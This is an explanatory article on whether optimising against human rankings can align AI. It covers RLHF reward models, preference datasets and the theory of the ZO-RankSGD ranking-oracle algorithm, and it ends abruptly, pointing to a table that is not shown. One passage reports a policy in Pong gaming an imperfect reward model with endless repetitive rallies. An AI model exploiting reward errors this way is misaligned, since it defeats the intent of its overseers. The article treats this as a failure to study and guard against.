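# Ranking-only feedback in RLHF: can optimising against human rankings align AI with what people intend?

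## How rankings are used to train AI, and the question they raise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards actions that earn more reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. A language model, which generates text in response to a request (the prompt), has no such score because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. RLHF uses human judgements instead. Usually, a person reads two or more responses to the same prompt and picks the best one.

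RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as now part of "post-training", the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training has several stages. In one, the model imitates example answers. In another, it practises on problems, such as mathematics, whose answers a program can check. RLHF belongs to preference fine-tuning, the stage that deals with qualities no program can check. Lambert illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different chatbot. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, but a reader can still prefer one.

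### Why people compare instead of scoring

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out the modern form of the method, using simulated robots and Atari games. They start from the difficulty of writing a reward function for a robot that scrambles an egg. The designer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation tends to produce behaviour that earns reward but isn't what people wanted. Yet people who could neither write that function nor steer the robot can often recognise a good attempt.

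The researchers showed raters (the people who compare outputs) pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. A rater chose the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. Raters took three to five seconds on average to answer. A simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 such choices, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, which is a reason to ask raters for rankings rather than marks out of ten. Scores are cardinal feedback, which puts a number on each option and so also shows how much better one is than another. Rankings are ordinal feedback, which gives only an order. A rater who marks one response 7 and another 4 records the size of the gap between them, but a rater who only says the first is better leaves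 that size unknown.

Scores contain more information than rankings, because an order can be worked out from scores but not the reverse. Asking people to compare things directly can still give a more accurate order than asking them for scores. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In each one, the researchers randomly assigned 100 participants to give numbers or to compare pairs, then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes. For distances between cities, the converted scores were wrong 46% of the time and the direct comparisons 17%. For the areas of circles, the figures were 18% and 6%. Direct comparison had a lower error rate and was faster in all seven tasks. The median participant spent 84 seconds comparing the distances and 305 seconds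 estimating them. Shah and colleagues' explanation is that people do not compare two things by first scoring each one.

Most of these tasks had a true answer, but judging a chatbot's reply often doesn't. Comparisons had almost no advantage in the task closest to judging text, which was rating advertising taglines. That task had no true answer, so the researchers counted how often participants disagreed with one another. They disagreed 29% of the time with comparisons and 31% with converted scores. A comparison also carries less information than a score, at most one bit, while a score from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend comparisons only where they are sufficiently less noisy than scores, and suggest first measuring the noise of both on a few items with known answers.

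### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard example of the full procedure is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors as raters. The raters first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. This produced the starting version of the policy. "Policy" is the usual word for the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses.

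The researchers then sampled between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a rater ranked them. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses gave six comparisons and a ranking of nine gave 36. Records of which response a rater preferred are called preference data.

The next step is to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Its training assumes that the raters' choices come from a latent objective, an unobserved function whose values determine which response a rater puts first. The reward model is an attempt to reconstruct that function from the choices.

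Real raters are not perfectly consistent, so the reconstruction needs a rule that links hidden values to uncertain choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Suppose A has reward 2 and B has reward 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so raters should choose A roughly 73 times in 100. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give exactly the same figure, because only the difference enters the formula. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

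Training uses the rule in reverse, to infer scores from the recorded choices. The penalty for each stored pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the reward model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one. It is about 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher and about 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. Adjusting the network to minimise the total penalty makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

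The Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the rater picks the best of all the options, then the best of what remains, and so on. For three responses the probability of the order A, B, C is

P(A, B, C) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))] × exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))].

With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first fraction is about 0.67 and the second about 0.73, so the order A, B, C should appear in about 49% of rankings. The reverse order, C, B, A, should appear in about 2%. For two options, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Most reward models learn from pairs, but Lambert notes that Starling, an early open model, used a reward model trained on whole rankings.

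In the last step the policy produces responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. It averages, over the policy's own responses, the logarithm of the factor by which each response's probability has changed since the start. A response that is now twice as probable contributes log 2, or about 0.69. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

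The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and strong enough optimisation will exploit its errors. Christiano and colleagues saw this happen in Pong when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the true goal, and in some runs the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes.

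The procedure worked very well by the measure Ouyang and colleagues chose. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which also had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), in about 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the same GPT-3. A separate group of raters, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Because the measure was itself a preference, it shows only that the policy learned to produce what raters pick, which is narrower than doing what users want.

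People did only a small part of the judging. The raters ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts. In the final stage, the reward model scored all the responses to another 31,000 prompts, without human labels. Later methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) drop the separate reward model and train the policy on the stored pairs, but they can also reuse each human judgment many times.

### The claim that a ranking oracle can align AI

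Another approach comes from a branch of optimisation theory called zeroth-order optimisation, which improves a set of parameters by trying nearby points, without computing the gradient (the direction in which the objective changes fastest). It suits a "black box", a function that we can test without knowing its formula. Human taste looks like such a function, except that people can rank options more readily than they can score them.

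Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023) build their theory on this observation in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*. They model the human judge as an oracle, an idealised source that answers one fixed type of question about a hidden function f. The simplest kind, a comparison oracle, receives two points and returns the one with the better value of f. Tang and colleagues generalise this to an (m,k)-ranking oracle, which receives m points and returns the best k in order. Because f is to be minimised, "best" means lowest.

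Take a (5,3)-ranking oracle. It receives five points, x₁ to x₅, and returns (1,3,2). The answer means that

f(x₁) ≤ f(x₃) ≤ f(x₂) ≤ the smaller of f(x₄) and f(x₅).

Point 1 is the best, followed by point 3 and then point 2. Points 4 and 5 are no better than these, and their order relative to each other is unknown. Five points form ten pairs, and this one answer gives the order of nine of them. It doesn't show how large the differences are, so point 1 may be slightly better than point 3 or much better. In the same notation, a comparison oracle is a (2,1)-ranking oracle, a request to pick the single best of m options is an (m,1) query, and a complete ranking is an (m,m) query.

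*Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang et al., ICLR 2024) presents ZO-RankSGD, an algorithm that uses human rankings to update parameters directly, without a reward model. People provide the rankings during optimisation, in response to the algorithm's latest queries. The abstract calls the method a "new and effective approach for aligning Artificial Intelligence (AI) with human intentions".

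The experiments behind that phrase are modest. Tang and colleagues used human rankings to improve pictures from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Their algorithm adjusted the random noise from which the model builds a picture and left the model unchanged, and the researchers did the ranking themselves. They show examples in which fingers and eyes look more accurate, or orange juice requested in the prompt finally appears. They also trained policies for simulated robots, but those rankings came from the task's true reward, not from people. Later work has brought the approach closer to language models. *ComPO* (2025) applies comparison oracles to preference alignment, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) continues the work on zeroth-order methods.

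There are four separate questions in asking whether optimising against human rankings can align an AI with what people intend, and answering one does not settle the others. For example, an algorithm could converge on exactly what its raters rank first while the system's users want something else.

1. Can an optimiser work from order alone? A ranking reveals which of several nearby settings is best but not how much there is to gain by moving towards it. Tang and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches a stationary point, where the slope of the objective is zero, if the objective is smooth and the oracle always ranks correctly. They leave a theory of mistaken rankings to future work.

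2. Can people supply enough rankings? Christiano and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to use human feedback directly as the reward for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. By their estimate, learning a reward model cut the amount of human interaction by a factor of roughly a thousand. An optimiser that does without one has to go back to a person for each new ranking.

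3. Does order hold enough information? Suppose a change to a model makes its answers slightly worse on one prompt and vastly better on another. A rater who compares the old and new answers records one loss and one win, and the two look equally important. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that ordinal feedback has fundamental limits, and reports that training with cardinal feedback produced models that people liked better.

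4. Do rankings express intentions? An intention is what someone wants the system to do, and it can differ from what they, or anyone else, would pick from a set of outputs. Ouyang and colleagues set out to make GPT-3 follow its users' intent, but most of the prompts came from customers, and the raters had to guess what those customers had meant. By their own description, the procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers.

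## What a ranking oracle assumes and what preference data contain

Tang and colleagues prove their result for an oracle that correctly ranks nearby settings of a function's inputs whenever the algorithm queries it. The people who produce RLHF data read texts, usually once, and often disagree. Whether a theorem about ranking oracles applies to an alignment project depends on these differences, and a team can check most of them in its own records.

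### How the oracle developed

Optimisation methods that use only the ranking of function values existed long before RLHF. *Parallel Distributed Block Coordinate Descent Methods based on Pairwise Comparison Oracle* (2014) gives the downhill simplex method, which Nelder and Mead published in 1965, as an early example. The method ranks a few points by the function's value and uses the ranking to build the next set of points.

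*Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) studies how to tune a search engine using comparisons made by people, in the form of its users' clicks. If the engine mixes the results of two ranking formulas into one list, the clicks indicate which formula the user prefers, though they don't measure how useful the results were. In a "bandit" problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among options while finding out which gives the most reward, and in a duelling bandit problem it sees only which of two options won.

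Yue and Joachims' algorithm compares the current formula with a slightly altered copy. If the copy wins, the formula moves a step toward it; otherwise the formula stays the same. The chance that one formula beats another is the share of users who prefer its results. The proof assumes a hidden quality function with a single peak, so the algorithm can't get stuck on a lower one. In their experiments, Yue and Joachims simulated users' choices, partly from a set of web searches with relevance labels.

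Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, had in mind an optician who changes a lens and asks "better or worse?". They let the oracle make mistakes, within a limit:

P(correct answer) ≥ 1/2 + min{δ₀, μ|f(x) − f(y)|^(κ−1)}.

Here f is the latent objective, and δ₀, μ and κ describe the person who answers. If κ = 1, the gap between the two values has no effect, and the person beats a coin toss by a fixed margin however close the options are. If κ is larger, the person is less reliable when the options are close. With κ = 2, μ = 0.1 and δ₀ = 0.4, for example, the person answers correctly at least 80% of the time when the values differ by 3 and at least 60% when they differ by 1, but may do so only 50.1% of the time when they differ by 0.01. The theory also requires f to be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction like a bowl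 and has a single lowest point.

*A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (Cai, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) uses comparisons to estimate the gradient itself. The method takes a small random step z from the current point and records whether f went up or down. This one bit approximates the sign of z · ∇f, the slope in the direction of the step. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1). A small step along (1, −1) raises f, because 3 − 1 is positive, so the first component must be larger than the second. A small step along (1, −4) lowers f, because 3 − 4 is negative, so the first component must be less than four times the second. More steps narrow down the gradient's direction but can't determine its length, since (6, 2) would give the same answers. The paper assumes that f is convex, that a few parameters account for most of its slope, and that κ = 1.

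Tang and colleagues extended the theory from pairs to rankings. They also dropped the assumption of convexity, which they considered particularly unrealistic for human preferences. This weakened the guarantee, because a point with zero slope is the best point on a convex function but may be only a local dip or a saddle on a general one. Their proof also assumes that the rankings contain none of the mistakes that Jamieson's and Cai's teams had allowed.

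Researchers still commonly assume exact answers. In November 2026, Richtárik and Mahran proved in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* that minimising a smooth convex function takes the same number of queries with exact comparisons as with exact function values, up to logarithmic factors. That number still grows with the number of parameters.

### What the datasets record

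Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, who read one or two sentences about each task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. When a contractor called two clips equal, the researchers gave each clip half a vote. When a contractor could not compare them, the researchers left the pair out. They also assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. As a check, they ran the same training with a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. This program was a real comparison oracle, which was possible only because the tasks already had a reward function.

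The InstructGPT raters themselves wrote about a fifth of the prompts in the ranking data. Ouyang and colleagues selected raters with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. The raters had detailed instructions and a chat room for questions, and they could skip a prompt if its purpose was very unclear. The researchers asked them to prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

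Meta collected a much larger dataset for its Llama 2 chat models, with 1,418,091 comparisons. In *Llama 2*, Touvron and colleagues (2023) had raters write a prompt and choose between two responses. Raters also marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Some raters followed guidelines on helpfulness and others followed guidelines on safety, so an answer explaining how to make a bomb could be preferred under the helpfulness guidelines but rejected under the safety guidelines.

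These grades record the strength of each preference as well as its direction, and a pure ranking method would discard the strength. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) represents each graded record as a prompt, two responses and a whole number whose sign shows which response won and whose size shows by how much. Touvron and colleagues used the grades to require a wider gap in reward where the preference was stronger, and in one version the extra margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The developers of HelpSteer2, another dataset, instead multiplied the training penalty by 3, 2 or 1. Afsharrad and colleagues object that nobody derived such numbers from a model of how people assign grades. Their method learns the boundaries between grades from the data, and it predicted the strength of a preference to within one grade about 85% of the time.

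Community Alignment is one of the largest and best documented recent datasets of human preferences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, and had to complete training and pass attention tests. At each turn of a conversation they picked the best of four responses, and for 44% of the comparisons they also explained their choice in writing. Picking the best of four is a (4,1) answer in the notation of ranking oracles. It settles three of the six possible pairs and leaves the other three responses unranked against each other.

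Some raters are members of the public rather than hired workers. The French government runs a website, compar:IA, where people put questions to chatbots and vote on the answers. By February 2026 it had gathered more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its data were in French (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026).

Not all raters are people. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million for training. Human annotators checked a small part under a strict protocol. They could consult search engines and language models but had to make the final judgement themselves. Language models guided by those human labels then judged more pairs. Together, the human and model labels covered about a million pairs. Reward models and language models did all the filtering and labelling for the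 remaining tens of millions.

### Comparing the oracle with the data

A team that wants to rely on an oracle theorem can go through six points.

| Point to check | Ranking oracle in the theorems | Typical preference data |
|---|---|---|
| What is compared | Settings of the parameters | Responses to one prompt |
| Distance between options | Small steps from the current setting | Distinct texts, often from different models |
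| Timing | Answers on demand, at points the algorithm picks | A stored record of earlier models' outputs |
| Errors | None, or errors within a stated limit | Slips, ties, skipped pairs |
| Whose objective | One fixed function | Many people's judgements, under varying instructions |
| Scope of the verdict | The whole policy | One prompt or one conversation |

Tang and colleagues' algorithm compares points reached by known random steps, and when one point ranks above another, it moves along the difference between the two steps. A preference between texts comes with no such steps. If both responses came from the same model, they were generated with identical parameters and differ only because of random sampling, so there is no parameter difference for the convergence proof to use. Turning the preference into a change of parameters then requires another method, such as a reward model or the DPO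 formula, which brings its own assumptions. Unless the generation log links each response to a known change in the parameters, the theorem doesn't apply, and collecting more data of the same kind won't help.

**Distance between options.** Comparisons reveal a slope only if the points are close together. Tang and colleagues prove that the expected update agrees with the true slope by at least

‖∇f(x)‖ − C μ L,

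where ‖∇f(x)‖ is the steepness at the current point, μ is the scale of the random steps, L limits how fast the slope can change, and C depends on the number of parameters. Suppose the steepness is 1 and C × L is 2. With μ = 0.1 the guaranteed agreement is 0.8. With μ = 0.5 it is zero, and the update may not improve f at all. Yet if μ is too small, people can't tell the options apart, so Tang and colleagues advise keeping it as small as human discrimination allows.

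Dataset builders have good reasons to collect varied responses rather than similar ones. Touvron and colleagues sampled the two responses from different versions of the model, with different amounts of randomness, to increase variety. Zhang and colleagues found that even this kind of sampling can leave responses too alike in the values they express. When they drew four responses independently from one model, only 15% of the sets, on average across models, included a response that leaned towards traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values at once raised the figure to 60%. A person who would have chosen the missing kind of response can't show that by ranking the others. Anyone using stored data should therefore check whether the options include what different users might want, while anyone optimising directly against rankings should check whether raters can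 reliably distinguish outputs from neighbouring settings.

**Timing.** Each step of an oracle algorithm uses fresh answers about points near its current position. A fixed dataset can't supply these once the policy has changed, so the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to improve at each step. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons involved outputs from models trained only to imitate example answers, and fewer came from policies already trained by reinforcement learning. Touvron and colleagues collected comparisons in weekly batches because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy's outputs change. They held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. A team with stored data can run a similar check by looking up which model version wrote each response, then measuring how well the reward model predicts people's choices between the current policy's outputs.

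The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data, reports close to 80% agreement between people on 300 pairs. Theorems that assume an error-free oracle, including those of Tang and colleagues and of Richtárik and Mahran, therefore don't strictly apply to human raters.

Theorems that assume a noisy oracle may still apply, depending on the kind of noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of picking the better of two nearly equal responses is about 1/2 plus a quarter of the difference in reward, so it approaches 1/2 as the difference vanishes. This linear relationship corresponds to κ = 2 in Jamieson and colleagues' formula. Their theory covers that case, at least for strongly convex functions, but Cai and colleagues' guarantee requires κ = 1. The Llama 2 data suggest that similar responses are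 harder to rank. The helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of the raters' choices on helpfulness pairs marked "significantly better" and 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". The raters also agreed with each other more often when the responses were clearly different.

Mistakes should also be independent of one another, as Yue and Joachims explicitly assume. Pairs taken from one person's ranking are not independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs as if they were separate judgements, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, so they kept all the pairs from each ranking together. A team can check what kind of noise a dataset has by showing some pairs twice, to the same rater and to different raters, and comparing the results for close and clear cases.

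An oracle answers every query, but the datasets leave out pairs that raters could not compare and prompts that they skipped. Touvron and colleagues also excluded from the Llama 2 safety data every case in which a rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because they believed that people would prefer the safer response. That may be sensible policy, but it means that some of the data reflect the designers' rule rather than the raters' choices. The checklist should include the number of exclusions and the reasons for them.

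Every theorem in this line of work assumes a single function f that stays the same across all queries. Changing the instructions can break that assumption even with a single rater, as when the InstructGPT raters switched from prioritising helpfulness to prioritising truthfulness and harmlessness. Touvron and colleagues trained two reward models to handle their two sets of guidelines. Pooling several people's answers can cause a worse problem, because majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No function f can produce that pattern, so the algorithm then has no objective to converge on.

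Whether a team can detect this depends on what the dataset recorded. Zhang and colleagues list an earlier public dataset from Anthropic, HH, with 169,352 comparisons by 115 people and no record of who made which. Another, PRISM, identifies its 1,500 raters but has only one rater per prompt, so a slip looks the same as a sincere difference of opinion. Community Alignment has at least ten raters on each of 2,582 prompts, which makes it possible to tell the two apart. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreement among raters, notes that HelpSteer2 at first included only the average of its annotators' scores, and that the individual annotations were added later.

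### Why a person can't rank two sets of weights

The difficulty in the last row of the table is the hardest to work around. If a researcher slightly changed the 175 billion parameters (or weights) of InstructGPT and asked a rater whether the new version was better, the rater would learn nothing from reading the weights. The rater would have to judge the model's behaviour, which consists of a probability distribution over responses for every possible prompt. A rater can read only a few samples, so the better version can easily lose because of which prompts came up and which response each version happened to produce.

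Small changes make this worse. If the new version would win 51% of all possible comparisons, one comparison is barely more informative than a coin toss. The standard error of a win rate near one half is about 0.5/√n after n independent comparisons, so around 10,000 comparisons are needed for an edge of one percentage point to be twice the standard error. All of those comparisons go towards estimating a single answer from the oracle, which an algorithm may need to query thousands of times.

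The examples that motivated the theory don't have this problem. Cai and colleagues describe a person who wears a robotic exoskeleton and compares the comfort of two settings, feeling directly what the parameters do. In Tang and colleagues' picture experiment, each setting of the random noise gives one picture, and the rater sees all of it. An optician's patient looks through the whole lens. Nobody can take in all of a language model's behaviour this way, so something else has to substitute for direct judgement.

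The most direct substitute is a win rate on a sample of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often raters preferred each model's outputs to a fixed baseline's, on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. This assesses the whole policy for that mix of prompts but, like any ordinal measure, ignores the size of each win.

An easier substitute is the average score from a reward model, but this score is only as accurate as the model's predictions for the new policy's outputs.

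ComPO, the method in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, uses stored pairs instead. It changes the weights slightly and counts the new weights as better if they make the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. This compares two sets of weights, as the theorems require, and the algorithm can make the comparison at any time. However, no person has seen anything the altered model wrote. The convergence proof therefore has to assume that the likelihood test is compatible with the latent objective, a link that a human judge was supposed to provide.

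A team can test that assumption on a small scale by saving several versions of the model, having people compare their outputs on new prompts, and counting how often the substitute gives the same winner. Some of the versions should be close together, because the algorithm relies on comparisons between such versions.

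## Turning rankings directly into an update: the ZO-RankSGD algorithm

An optimiser can use rankings to update parameters directly if the rater sees the full effect of each parameter setting and the optimiser knows how the settings differ, because ranking the outputs then also ranks the parameter changes. Tang and colleagues' algorithm, ZO-RankSGD, uses that ranking to find a direction in which the latent objective f decreases. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, which takes many small, partly random steps that tend to reduce the objective.

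### One round of the algorithm

A round starts from the current setting x, a list of d numbers.

1. The algorithm draws m random vectors ξ₁, …, ξₘ from the standard normal distribution and forms the trial points x + μξ₁, …, x + μξₘ. The constant μ controls how far these points lie from x.
2. The oracle ranks the trial points, or the best k of them.
3. The algorithm builds a graph with one node per trial point. It draws an arrow, called an edge, from i to j whenever the ranking shows that point i is better than point j.
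4. It averages the differences ξⱼ − ξᵢ over all the edges, always worse minus better, and moves x the opposite way.

In symbols, with E for the set of edges, |E| for their number and η for the step size,

g = (1/|E|) × the sum of (ξⱼ − ξᵢ) over all edges (i, j),

new x = x − ηg.

Each difference leads from a better point to a worse one, so g points roughly uphill and subtracting it lowers f.

A case with two parameters is small enough to work by hand. Let f(x) be the squared length of x, which is lowest at (0, 0), and start from x = (1, 0), where f = 1. With μ = 0.1 and perturbations (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, −1), the trial points are (1.1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their values are 1.21, 0.82 and 1.01, but the algorithm receives only the order: second, third, first. That gives three edges and three differences:

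- third minus second: (0, −1) − (−1, 1) = (1, −2)
- first minus second: (1, 0) − (−1, 1) = (2, −1)
- first minus third: (1, 0) − (0, −1) = (1, 1)

They add up to (4, −2), and dividing by 3 gives g = (1.33, −0.67). A step size of 0.3 leads to (0.6, 0.2), where f = 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. The true gradient at the start was (2, 0), so the estimate was about 27° off and the step moved partly sideways, but it still reduced f by 60%.

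The sum can be computed without listing the edges. In a complete ranking of m points, the perturbation in place j has weight 2j − m − 1. For three points the weights are −2, 0 and 2, so the middle one contributes nothing and the sum is 2 × (1, 0) − 2 × (−1, 1) = (4, −2), as before. If the oracle ranks only the best k, those points keep the same weights and every unranked point gets weight k. A (5,3) answer therefore has weights −4, −2 and 0 for the ranked points and 3 for each of the other two.

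The step size also matters, since a step of 1.5 in the same example would have overshot to (−1, 1), where f = 2. Tang and colleagues use a line search to let the oracle choose the step too. The oracle compares the current point with the points reached by several steps along −g, each step a fixed fraction of the one before. Steps of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 give f values of 0.56, 0.22 and 0.47, and staying put gives 1, so the oracle picks the step of 0.5.

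This extra query is also the user's only sign of progress, since nobody sees the values of f. If the current point ranks first, no step improved on it. That can mean x is close to a low point, g was a poor estimate, or all the steps were too long.

### Why order reveals a downhill direction

The argument starts from a single comparison. Draw two perturbations and set

ĝ = sign(f(x + μξ₁) − f(x + μξ₂)) × (ξ₁ − ξ₂).

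The sign is +1 if the first point is worse and −1 otherwise, so ĝ always runs from the better perturbation to the worse. Lemma 1 of Tang and colleagues states that

∇f(x) · E[ĝ] ≥ ‖∇f(x)‖ − C_d μL,

where E[ĝ] is the average of ĝ over the random draws. The right-hand side is the margin that limited how far apart the options could be, with the constant C now written C_d.

Suppose first that f has no curvature over such short distances. The worse point is then always the one whose perturbation goes further uphill, so the component of ĝ along the gradient is never negative, and it averages 2/√π, or about 1.13. Curvature can reverse some of these comparisons, but only when the two perturbations go uphill by nearly the same amount, so each reversal adds only a small error. The proof bounds the total of these errors by the term C_d μL.

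Since rankings don't show how steep the slope is, the algorithm takes the same steps on a gentle slope as on a steep one. An optimiser that uses the true gradient slows down near a minimum because the gradient shrinks there. ZO-RankSGD needs a smaller η or a line search to do the same.

### The convergence guarantee

Tang and colleagues assume that f is twice differentiable, that its slope changes at a limited rate (L-smoothness), that its values never fall below some number f*, and that every ranking is correct. After T rounds from a starting point x₀, the smallest gradient length along the way is on average at most

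(f(x₀) − f*)/(ηT) + C_d μL + (ηL/2) × V.

The starting gap f(x₀) − f* matters less as the number of rounds grows. The middle term is the curvature error from Lemma 1. V bounds the average squared length of g, a measure of how noisy the estimates are. A larger η closes the starting gap faster but increases the effect of the noise. Choosing η = 1/√(dT) and μ = √(d/T)/C_d balances these effects, and the whole bound then shrinks as O(√(d/T)).

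Halving the gradient bound therefore takes four times as many rounds, and doubling the number of parameters takes twice as many. *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities* (Ye, 2025), a paper on stochastic functions (those with random variation), restates the result as a complexity of O(d/ε²) for reaching a gradient of length ε. These results don't give an actual number of rounds, because the constants depend on L and f*, which nobody knows for a human judge.

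A small gradient also doesn't show that x is a good setting, because the function can be nearly flat at values far above its minimum. For example, the Rosenbrock function, one of the paper's test functions, has a long curved valley whose floor slopes only gently towards the minimum. The bound applies to the flattest of the T points visited, and the rankings don't show which one that was. However, the proof also bounds the average gradient length over all the points, so a point picked at random from the run meets the same bound on average.

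A more practical difficulty is that μ has to shrink as T grows, but people must still be able to see the differences between outputs. If raters cannot distinguish outputs when the perturbation is smaller than some μ₀, the term C_d μ₀L stays in the bound however long they continue, and the theorem no longer guarantees progress below that level.

Ye also points out that the theorem gives no faster rate for convex functions and doesn't use the standard assumptions for noisy objectives. Ye further objects that the graph has on the order of m² edges, so each round takes a lot of computation. That objection matters less, because the weights 2j − m − 1, from the appendix of the original paper, give the same estimate without the graph.

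A companion paper on functions without noise (Ye, 2025) gives a simpler rule with a sharper guarantee. The rule averages the perturbations of the best quarter of the points, subtracts the average of the worst quarter, and moves in that direction. On smooth, strongly convex functions with exact rankings, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy, so each further digit takes about the same number of queries. This nearly matches the convergence rate of methods that use the function's values. Using the worst quarter as well as the best makes convergence nearly twice as fast.

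Exact rankings are still the least realistic assumption for human raters, and several papers relax it. *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (2025) optimises with comparisons that may be wrong, though only in numerical tests. In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying drop the Bradley–Terry model's logistic rule and don't assume that the link between value and preference is known. Their guarantee is the usual zeroth-order kind with added terms for noise, and their experiments use synthetic preferences.

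Ye's paper on stochastic functions treats another kind of noise, in which each round draws a random version of f and the oracle ranks all the points correctly by that version. This could describe a panel whose members are each consistent and take turns ranking. Ye derives a query count that matches that of methods using noisy values, and concludes that rankings are enough to achieve the same efficiency. A simple case shows that this can't hold in general. Suppose that two versions in three improve by 1 if x moves left, and the third improves by 10 if x moves right. Each version worsens by the same amount if x moves the other way. Moving right is then better on average. If the third version improved by only 1, moving left would be better, yet every ranking would be identical. No method using only rankings can tell these two situations apart, so the result needs some further condition that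 excludes such cases.

### Ranking ten items or picking the best of a hundred

An oracle can supply many comparisons at once, and their number is a poor guide to their value. Tang and colleagues bound the average squared length of g by

V = 2d/|E| + (N/|E|²) × M₂ + M₁.

N counts the pairs of edges that share a point, with each pair counted in both orders. M₁ and M₂ depend on f and μ, and neither exceeds 2d. For an (m,k)-ranking oracle, the number of edges is

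|E| = km − (k² + k)/2.

Ranking all of ten items gives 45 edges, while picking the best of a hundred gives 99. Those 99 comparisons all involve the same winner, so averaging them removes less noise than it would if every comparison used fresh perturbations. The winner's perturbation is better than the others along the slope, but its components in every other direction are random. Those random components appear in all 99 differences, so averaging can't remove them. In the complete ranking of ten, each perturbation appears in only nine of the 45 differences, and those in the middle places largely cancel out.

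The factor N/|E|² measures this overlap. For the ten ranked items, N is 720 and the factor is 720/45², or about 0.36. For the best of a hundred, N is 9,702 and the factor is 9,702/99², or about 0.99. As m grows with k fixed, the factor approaches 1/k, so showing more options to someone who picks a single winner does not reduce this part of the noise. Ranking the best three of a hundred lowers the factor to 0.34.

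These factors somewhat exaggerate the difference. The analysis assumes g has the same average as the estimate from a single comparison, which is exactly true only when the oracle ranks every point. The best of a hundred points is usually exceptionally good, so its perturbation goes further in the right direction. If the function is linear over the range of the perturbations, the component of g along the slope averages about 2.5 for the best of a hundred and 1.13 for the ten ranked points. The typical angle between g and the true gradient accounts for both signal and noise. For 100 parameters, the table shows this angle, which would be about 90° for a random direction.

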